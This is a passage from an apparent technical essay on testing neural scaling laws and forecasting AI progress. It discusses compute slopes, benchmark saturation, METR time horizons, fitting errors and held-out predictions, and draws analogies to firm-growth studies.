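| Separate constant for each range of compute | 0.0050 | 2.8 points |
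| Flexible rising curve | 0.0049 | 2.4 points |
| S-curve | 0.0049 | 2.2 points |

A line with zero slope had a coverage error only 1.4 points larger than the S-curve's. Their fitting penalties differ more clearly, with the S-curve's about a fifth lower. Compute clearly helps to predict the boundary, but a coverage error of two points does not establish that the slope b stayed the same.

Successive periods also shared many base models. Llama 3 8B was the base for 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. When the next period mostly adds new fine-tuned versions of the same base models, the test shows whether post-training has improved at fixed compute, but it is weaker evidence of whether a new generation of base models benefits as much from extra compute.

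Comparing periods only where their ranges of compute overlap also leaves extrapolation untested. A boundary that works at 10^24 FLOP in two successive periods could still be wrong at 10^26, where neither period has data.

### Size slopes over several years

For a longer period, the same study includes a separate analysis. Zhang and colleagues modelled the odds of reaching a given score as a power of parameter count, with one exponent for the early data and another for the late data. They also allowed for improvement over time at every model size. The table shows their estimates, including the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model.

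| Benchmark | Early size slope | Late size slope | 13B boundary, early | 13B boundary, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.47 | 15% | 52% |

These slopes are measured against parameter count rather than compute, so they do not estimate b and are even less comparable to α_C. If the logarithm of parameter count is natural, as the notation suggests, doubling a model's size multiplied its odds on MATH Level 5 by 1.19 early on and by 1.69 later. A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data could alter these slopes even if the compute slope stayed the same.

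Forecasts from one quarter to the next can be good despite such a large change. Suppose the MATH slope rose steadily from 0.25 to 0.76 over 15 quarters, or about 0.034 a quarter. For a model ten times larger than the point where the old and new curves cross, one quarter's change would raise a predicted score of 50% to only 52%. After all 15 quarters, a forecaster who kept the original slope would predict 50% where the new one gives 76%. Refitting the boundary each quarter keeps this error from accumulating.

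The actual change may not have been gradual, since the model allows only two slopes. The early MMLU-Pro slope is suspect too. Most questions have ten options, so a boundary of 15% is close to guessing, and larger models cannot show much advantage when nearly all models guess. An estimate of exactly 0.00 might also mean the fit hit a lower limit, because the study's main curves do not allow negative slopes. The published table gives no standard errors, so a homogeneity test is impossible.

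The change in height is much larger than these uncertainties. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the odds at the MATH boundary rose about 500-fold. At the late slope, the same improvement from size alone would take roughly 3,600 times as many parameters. Mathematics scores, like the volatility of manufacturing firms, changed far more at a given size than a comparison of slopes would suggest.

### Saturation and training for the test

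A steep slope can produce small gains when scores are near the ceiling. With the late slopes given above, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model raises its MATH boundary from 94% to 96% and its MMLU-Pro boundary from 52% to 60%. MATH has the steeper slope on the odds scale, but a plot of raw scores would suggest that size matters more for MMLU-Pro.

On an older version of the leaderboard, saturation seems to have removed most of the relationship between compute and scores. By the third of four periods, all six benchmarks had levelled off, and only MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, still showed a clear benefit from more compute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. Either problem would flatten the score curve without changing how loss falls with compute.

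Among closed frontier models in Epoch AI's data, scores on GPQA Diamond rose with training compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest did not. Scores on the two mathematics tests may already have been too close to the maximum to rise much further. Differences in reasoning training could also explain the result, because this training varies widely between models and is not counted in pretraining compute.

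Developers can also train models on questions similar to those in a benchmark, without using its actual questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines how this practice distorts comparisons. Such training can make scores look more predictable from compute. It can also make the effects of compute hard to separate from those of release date, because newer models have often had more of this training.

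Training on benchmark-style questions can flatten or steepen the curve of scores against compute, depending on which models receive it. If small models fail mainly because they mishandle the question format, this training raises their scores most and flattens the curve. If only developers with large budgets do it, the curve becomes steeper. Either way, the compute slope appears to change between periods, although pretraining may be as efficient as before.

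Leaked questions are a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of them in the 2025 AIME by predicting each model's score from its score on an older mathematics test, then checking whether models released after the contest did better than predicted. Across 90 models, they found a small positive shift (p = 0.15). The result is not clear evidence of leakage, but it does not rule out a modest effect.

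### METR's task time horizon

Benchmarks with a fixed maximum score are poorly suited to tracking progress over many years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against human completion time. The model's time horizon is the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

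In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows how long the frontier horizon took to double.

| Period of model releases | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17× |

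The first row relies on old estimates for the earliest models in both columns. All three periods include the most recent models, so they are not independent eras, but the shorter doubling times in the periods that start later suggest that growth accelerated.

The choice of tasks had a large effect. With the new set, the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the revision slightly changed the quantity METR estimates, and the growth rate changed with it. A new definition of growth probably helped raise β for American manufacturers in the same way.

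Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. But the slope could change if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

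The time humans need for a task may also be an uneven scale for its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased as task length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

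Frontier models crossed most of the easy stretch between the releases of GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of 60 minutes. Horizons could have grown unusually fast in that period even if the underlying ability improved at a steady rate. The easy stretch cannot explain the continued growth beyond 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days between the two models.

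### Forecasts from a nearly saturated test

In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative.

The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the old doubling time of 196 days, a five-hour horizon would have grown to about 6.5 hours in the two and a half months between the two releases. That is within the interval, so this result alone does not show that the older trend had broken. Several results in the same direction would be more informative, but METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models accurately.

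Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at five of those. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Because this kind of error grows with the horizon, it changes the slope of the trend. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

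In November 2026, METR published a revised assessment that included more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are both growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

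### Different kinds of work

METR's main time horizons cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons differed widely. It expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the growth rates are similar, the domains differ mainly in the height of their trend lines, as industries did in many of the firm studies.

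It is less clear whether the pattern extends to work that a computer cannot easily grade. Reinforcement learning suits coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap at one point in time. Measuring whether models improve at a different rate on such work would require testing several generations of them on the same tasks.

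In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

A 33-fold difference in level could reflect messier tasks or a stricter definition of success, even if the trend is the same. The slower growth is stronger evidence against the idea that all domains improve at a similar rate, but four months is a short period. Naam's comparison also uses horizons inferred from an index of general capability, and that conversion may explain part of the discrepancy.

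### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests of different difficulty. This postpones saturation, since harder tests can separate models that have reached the ceiling on easier ones. There is some evidence that the index's growth has accelerated again since the jump that came with reasoning models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research and development.

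The evidence for that explanation is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The figure also describes one company rather than the whole frontier. "Twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level, which Fithian's results call into question for time horizons.

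### Growth rates and compute slopes

None of these trends alone is enough to determine the compute slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation k·log C + b, where C is compute, k is the compute slope, and b grows as recipes improve. If k stays constant, yearly progress is k times the yearly growth in log C, plus the yearly growth in b. The table shows four hypothetical cases on that paper's scale.

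| Case | k | Compute growth per year | Gain from compute | Gain from recipes | Total gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 4.1× | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Lower slope, faster recipe gains | 0.10 | 4.1× | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Same slope, faster recipe gains | 0.20 | 4.1× | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Same slope, slower compute growth | 0.20 | 2× | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Halving k leaves the yearly trend at 0.55 if recipes also improve faster. With k fixed at 0.20, the trend can double or fall by a quarter. If METR is right that AI-assisted research caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the third case is the closest match, although better research could also produce methods that raise k.

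The same ambiguity affects loss. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, considers a developer with a constant yearly budget of physical resources whose efficiency in turning them into compute doubles g times a year. After t years, the share of the original loss above E that remains is

(1 + (2^(gt) − 1)/(g·ln 2))^(−α_C).

Once t is large, this share is multiplied by about 2^(−α_C·g) each year. It eventually falls by about 6.7% a year whether the exponent is 0.10 and compute doubles every year, or the exponent is 0.20 and compute doubles every two years. A forecaster can estimate only the product α_C·g from the long-run trend, and needs separate data on compute to find the exponent.

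Reinforcement learning complicates even that step. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that the recent fast growth in horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. While that share is small, developers can increase it much faster than their total budget. If the share rises from 1% to 50% while total compute grows fourfold, compute for reinforcement learning grows 200-fold. An analyst who counts only pretraining compute would see scores rise faster than compute seems to explain, and might attribute the difference to better recipes or a steeper slope. To isolate k, analysts need models that differ in total compute but share a training recipe, including the share of compute used for reinforcement learning.

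## Applying the firm-growth check before extrapolating

Frey and colleagues compared two periods and ten sectors using one equation, one binning rule and one regression. The same design can test a neural scaling law before anyone extrapolates it. The test needs losses from controlled training runs, because benchmark trends mix the effect of compute with the effect of changes in training recipes. The analyst chooses the quantity to measure and the groups to compare in advance, fits every group the same way and compares the exponents. The analyst then varies the doubtful choices and predicts the results of larger runs left out of the fit.

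### Fixing the quantity, the equation and the groups

The analyst first has to choose an exponent, since α_C, α_N and α_D differ even when they describe the same runs. To forecast loss from compute, the natural choice is α_C in L = E + A·C^(−α_C), with one test text, one tokenizer and one way of counting compute. The equation has to include E because leaving it out can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also warns. The checklist in *(Mis)Fitting* covers the smaller decisions, including the starting values of the fitting program.

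A wrong equation leaves a pattern in the residuals, which are the differences between measured and fitted losses. Residuals should scatter around zero. If the measured losses lie above the curve at both ends and below it in the middle, the data bend more than the equation allows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends looking for such trends before committing a larger budget, because they reveal a changing slope or floor.

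Bryant and Liu warn that a fit applies only to one architecture, training recipe and kind of data. The analyst should therefore define an era by its architecture and training recipe, such as a 2017-style transformer with its usual settings, and a domain by its kind of text. Frey and colleagues had little freedom in choosing their groups, because the original study had fixed the first period and a standard industry classification supplied the sectors. AI has no such standard, so someone who draws the boundaries after seeing the losses may find a grouping in which the exponents happen to agree. If moving one model across a boundary changes the conclusion, the result depends on the grouping and the check has failed.

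### Fitting every group the same way

Unequal tuning can create a difference between exponents or hide one. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They chose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, at random. With four settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

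The same number of trials does not tune every model equally well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random choices came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A short search therefore leaves small models further from their best loss and makes the curve too steep. It can also put older designs at a disadvantage, since Lourie and colleagues found that transformers with the original placement of the normalisation layers (post-norm) were harder to tune than those with the modern placement (pre-norm).

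A fair comparison requires searching hyperparameters for each group until its loss stops improving, even if one group needs several times as many trials. Lourie and colleagues expect the remaining error to shrink as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of trials and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Four times as many trials would cut the error to a sixteenth if γ is 1, but only to half if γ is 4.

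*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) gives the most extensive guidance on choosing runs, based on 485 published models and more than 1,000 fitted laws. It recommends using at least five models per law, preferably of different sizes, because one unlucky run can spoil a fit and is hard to identify from the small models alone. It also recommends including losses from partway through training, but not from the first 10 billion tokens. Excluding those early losses cut the prediction errors for some model families, including OPT and Pythia, from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

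That advice suits large models, but the largest transformer in the scaling runs by Gundlach and colleagues was trained on only about 1.2 billion tokens, so the 10-billion-token rule would discard the whole experiment. Losses from partway through a run are also usually recorded before most of the learning rate decay, and Lourie and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate cut their squared prediction error by 98%. Partial runs are probably accurate enough to forecast within a few per cent, but not to compare exponents that differ by 0.004.

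The fitting program is another source of error. It usually tries many starting values and returns the single best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla equation to four published sets of runs in this way, then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Better software would narrow this range but not always eliminate it. In an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

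Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the full range of forecasts from near-best fits. They rewrite the equation so that raising any parameter raises every predicted loss, both within and beyond the range of the data. The predictions at the lowest and highest corners of a block of parameter values then bound every prediction in that block, so a program can discard blocks that cannot fit the data. If the range of forecasts for a single group is too wide for the forecast's purpose, comparing its exponent with another group's will not help.

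### How large a gap matters

Suppose two fits agree on the loss at some starting compute, share the same E, and have exponents that differ by Δα. After compute grows by a factor k, their predictions of the loss above E differ by a factor of

k^Δα.

The same gap can be expressed in compute. The steeper curve reaches the shallower curve's final loss with k^(Δα/α) times less compute, where α is the larger exponent. The table applies both formulas to the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, for an extrapolation from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, so k is one million.

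| Exponents | Δα | Gap in loss above E | Gap in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093 and 0.089 (modern and 2017-style transformers) | 0.004 | 6% | 1.8× |
| 0.093 and 0.067 (modern transformer and LSTM) | 0.026 | 43% | 48× |

A forecaster can also start from the largest acceptable error in the loss above E, τ, and solve for the exponent gap:

Δα = ln(1 + τ)/ln k.

| Growth in compute, k | Largest gap for a 5% error | For a 10% error | For a 20% error |
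|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0069 | 0.013 |

It is better to measure k from the middle of the data on a logarithmic scale than from the largest run, because two fitted lines usually agree best near the middle and have already begun to separate at the largest run. For runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and a forecast at 10^22, k is therefore closer to 1,000 (measured from 10^19) than to 100 (measured from 10^20).

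The right value of τ depends on the decision. *DataDecide* (2025) makes this point about choosing training data. Researchers need comparable models trained on many datasets to see which prediction errors would have led to the wrong choice, and therefore how small the error must be. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the best accuracy to expect is an error of about 4% of total loss. They found no widely adopted change to training that was based on a smaller improvement, and repeated runs of the same design can differ by up to 3.5%.

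But an error of 4% in total loss can correspond to a large error in compute. If the loss is 2.4 and E is 1.9, a 4% error is 0.096, or 19% of the loss above E. At an exponent of 0.093, that corresponds to a nearly sevenfold difference in compute. The tolerance for a long extrapolation should therefore be set relative to the loss above E.

### Comparing the exponents

Homogeneity tests such as Cochran's Q check whether the exponents are equal, but a forecaster needs to know whether they differ by more than the tolerance. One can check this by calculating a 95% interval for the gap between them and seeing whether it lies entirely within the tolerance, entirely outside it, or across the boundary. The table does this for a tolerance of 0.007, the gap that changes a forecast by about 10% over a millionfold extrapolation. The standard errors of 0.0005 correspond to the widest intervals that Gundlach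 and colleagues report, and the larger ones are hypothetical.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error of each exponent | 95% interval for the gap | Homogeneity test | Tolerance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.003 to 0.005 | Different | Close enough |
| Two transformers | 0.004 | 0.005 | −0.010 to 0.018 | Not different | Undecided |
| Transformer and LSTM | 0.026 | 0.0005 | 0.025 to 0.027 | Different | Too far apart |
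| Transformer and LSTM | 0.026 | 0.015 | −0.016 to 0.068 | Not different | Undecided |

In the first row, the homogeneity test rejects equality by more than five standard errors, although the gap would hardly affect a forecast. In the last row, the test does not reject equality, even though the gap would throw the forecast off by a factor of 48 in compute.

The second row may be the most realistic for the two transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning and the choice of data to cause larger errors than those they report. With a standard error of 0.005 on each exponent, their data would support a hundredfold extrapolation at the 10% standard but not a millionfold one. Even if two true exponents were identical, each would need a standard error below about 0.0025 to meet the 10% standard over a millionfold range.

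The firm result is also less conclusive by this standard. The manufacturing data are consistent with a change in β of up to 0.04, but a 10% tolerance for firms 1,000 times apart in size allows a change of only 0.014.

Realistic standard errors require more than the scatter around one fitted line. Bryant and Liu draw 200 random resamples of their training runs and refit the equation to each, which shows how much the result depends on particular runs. Exponents alone can still mislead, because a higher exponent often comes with a higher coefficient. Across the model families that Choshen and colleagues studied, three combinations of the Chinchilla equation's five parameters accounted for 99.5% of the variation. The predicted losses at the target compute are therefore worth comparing as well.

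### Varying the irreducible loss, the range and the measure of size

An error in E distorts the fitted exponent much more when losses are low. Suppose the true exponent is 0.10 and E is 1.9, but the analyst assumes E is 1.8. The fitted exponent would be about 0.097 near a loss of 5, but about 0.083 near a loss of 2.4. The second error, 0.017, is by itself more than twice the tolerance of 0.007. Groups with the same test text should share one value of E, and the analyst should repeat the comparison across the plausible range of E.

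Lourie and colleagues give an example in which this choice changes which architecture appears better. When they fitted pre-norm and post-norm transformers with separate values of E, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested. With a shared E, pre-norm stayed ahead. They also fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely, so differences between the curves far beyond the data mostly reflected differences in those estimates.

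To test whether the exponent depends on the fitting range, the analyst can drop the smallest runs and refit, then do the same with the largest. If the exponent moves steadily in one direction, it is an effective exponent, and its latest value is a poor guide to the next thousandfold increase. Cagnetta and colleagues say that one of their error bars reflects the choice of fitting window rather than purely statistical error.

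The choice of size measure can affect β more than the era does. Frey and colleagues refitted the manufacturing data with 10, 20 and 30 bins and with three measures of firm size. Changing the number of bins changed β by only about 0.01, but with 20 bins β was 0.195 for sales, 0.204 for employees and 0.256 for assets. The difference in β between sales and assets is 20 times the change they found between the two periods.

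The assets row also has the same slope, intercept, R² and standard error as the paper's main result for manufacturing after 1992, although the paper states that its main results use sales. Either the labels are wrong or the main comparison used assets. If it used assets, that would explain the rise from the original 0.20 to 0.25 more simply than the changed definition of growth. The match between the periods would still hold if both periods used the same measure.

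For neural networks, the equivalent check is to count parameters and compute in several ways. Lourie and colleagues tried six definitions of model size, with and without embeddings, the output layer and attention, and each gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's finding that the counting method strongly affects the exponent *a*, because a law can predict loss well and still imply a poor split of compute between model size and data.

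### Predicting larger runs

Agreement between groups shows only that they behave alike over the range of compute they cover. To test the extrapolation, the analyst sets aside the largest runs, fits the scaling law to the rest and compares the forecast with the measured losses. Ideally, the analyst publishes the forecast before the largest runs finish.

The team behind Delphi, a set of open language models, did this. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, its pre-registered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP. *Meta Models* (2026) describes the 81 smaller runs, which used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and seven larger ones. Across those seven, the team's forecasts had an average error of 0.018, compared with 0.149 for a plain Chinchilla fit to the 81 runs. If the loss above E is around 0.5, these errors are about 4%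 and 30% of it. The accuracy of the forecasts depended heavily on how the law was fitted, even with a consistent recipe and plenty of runs.

Delphi is also one of the four sets of runs for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found very different curves that fitted equally well. So an accurate forecast does not prove that the small runs ruled out the other curves.

A similar test has succeeded outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law for particle-physics models to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none above 3 × 10^18 FLOP. It then predicted five larger runs, up to 113 times that compute, with a maximum error of 0.66% of total loss. The error was larger as a percentage of the loss above E.

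The held-out run has to use enough additional compute to reveal a gap in the exponent. If random variation between runs is 2% of the loss above E, a gap of 0.007 in the exponent produces a difference twice that size only at about 270 times the starting compute. Repeating large runs also helps. For example, the Delphi team trained three copies at each of 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP.

Forecasts should also beat a trivial rule. Choshen and colleagues used the rule that a large model will do no better than the best small one, which had an average error of 18%. A scaling law with an error near 18% adds little to that rule.

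A scaling law that passes this test for loss may not pass it for benchmark scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used the Delphi models to predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The S-curve relating accuracy to loss fitted well, but the loss forecasts became inaccurate once enough large models were held out. Small errors in predicted loss then caused large errors in predicted accuracy.

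### Refitting after a failed prediction

The pattern of errors helps identify what went wrong. If the prediction misses several held-out runs by the same percentage of the loss above E, the coefficient has probably changed, perhaps because the larger runs used a different recipe. If that percentage grows with compute, the exponent or E is wrong. Runs at three or more well-separated levels of compute can help distinguish these two, because a wrong E eventually produces a constant difference in loss and a wrong exponent does not.

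After refitting with the failed runs included, the analyst needs a new, larger run to test the revised law. Someone who refits after every failure and never tests again will always have a curve that fits the earlier runs. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by testing each period's boundary on the next period's models.

A forecaster without the budget for a full set of new runs can keep the old exponent and refit the rest. Choshen and colleagues tried a version of this, borrowing the model-size term of the Chinchilla equation from another model family. For OLMo, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. For OPT, their error in predicting the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model was 15% from the 30-billion model, 25% from the 13-billion and 37% from the 8.7-billion. A wrong exponent would make the error grow with the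 gap in model size, but so could other faults in the borrowed term.

The forecaster can also shorten the extrapolation. For a known gap Δα, the error stays below τ as long as compute grows by less than a factor of (1 + τ)^(1/Δα). With a gap of 0.026, as between the transformer and the LSTM, a 10% tolerance allows about a 39-fold increase in compute.

### Where the comparison with firms fails

Frey's check tested β only within the range of sizes that both periods shared, but AI forecasts extend beyond the range of their data. AI models from two eras could follow the same curve between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and that curve could still bend at 10^23 FLOP.

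Later AI models also tend to use more compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it rises about 1,200-fold in five years. Suppose the exponent is 0.10 in two eras, but the later models use ten times as much compute and a better recipe that lowers the loss above E by a further 10%. A line from an early model to a later one would have a slope of 0.146, and an analyst could mistake the effect of the better recipe for a higher exponent.

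Adding a time trend to the regression does not remove the bias that Whitfill describes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). If a laboratory gives its biggest budget to its best recipe, the largest models will also be the most efficient for their year, and the estimated slope will be too steep. Frey's fits are less affected because they compare firms of all sizes within each period.

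The sample sizes also differ. The firm study pooled tens of thousands of growth rates for manufacturing, but few developers train frontier models, and many of them do not publish their losses. Choshen and colleagues could not draw general advice on the best mix of small runs from their model families, because most families covered different scales. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues had too few starting models across several orders of magnitude of compute to test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale.

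Small samples limit precision less in AI scaling studies than in firm-growth studies, because a controlled training run gives a point on the curve directly, usually with little noise. Frey and colleagues needed thousands of growth rates to calculate the 20 standard deviations that served as points in their regression. AI researchers mainly lack independent groups to compare and runs near the scale of the forecast.

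### Rerunning old methods

Controlled reruns, such as those by Gundlach and colleagues, resolve much of the objection about era and scale because they compare old and new methods over the same range of compute. They can also require little compute. The final experiments in that study took three days on eight V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million, which makes thorough tuning practical at small sizes.

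Working at small scale requires a much longer extrapolation. Gundlach's largest transformer used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so extrapolating to 10^26 FLOP spans a factor of about 500 million. Over that range, a 10% tolerance allows an exponent gap of only 0.005. The measured gap between the two transformers, 0.004, is just under that limit, and modest tuning errors could push it over. A modern rerun also replaces the original training data and tokenizer, so it isolates the method but doesn't recreate the whole era.

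A stronger test would repeat Delphi's smaller runs with an older recipe. Even if all 81 runs used the maximum of 3 × 10^20 FLOP, they would total 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute for Delphi's largest model. The extrapolation would then start from about a thousand times more compute than in Gundlach's experiments, but a forecast for 10^26 FLOP would still extend more than five orders of magnitude beyond that.

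Reruns at any scale cover only methods that people have already invented. The largest efficiency gains so far grow with compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that progress depends on more compute. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale precisely because developers were scaling up. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for different improvements, and rerunning existing methods can't show how much those would have helped.
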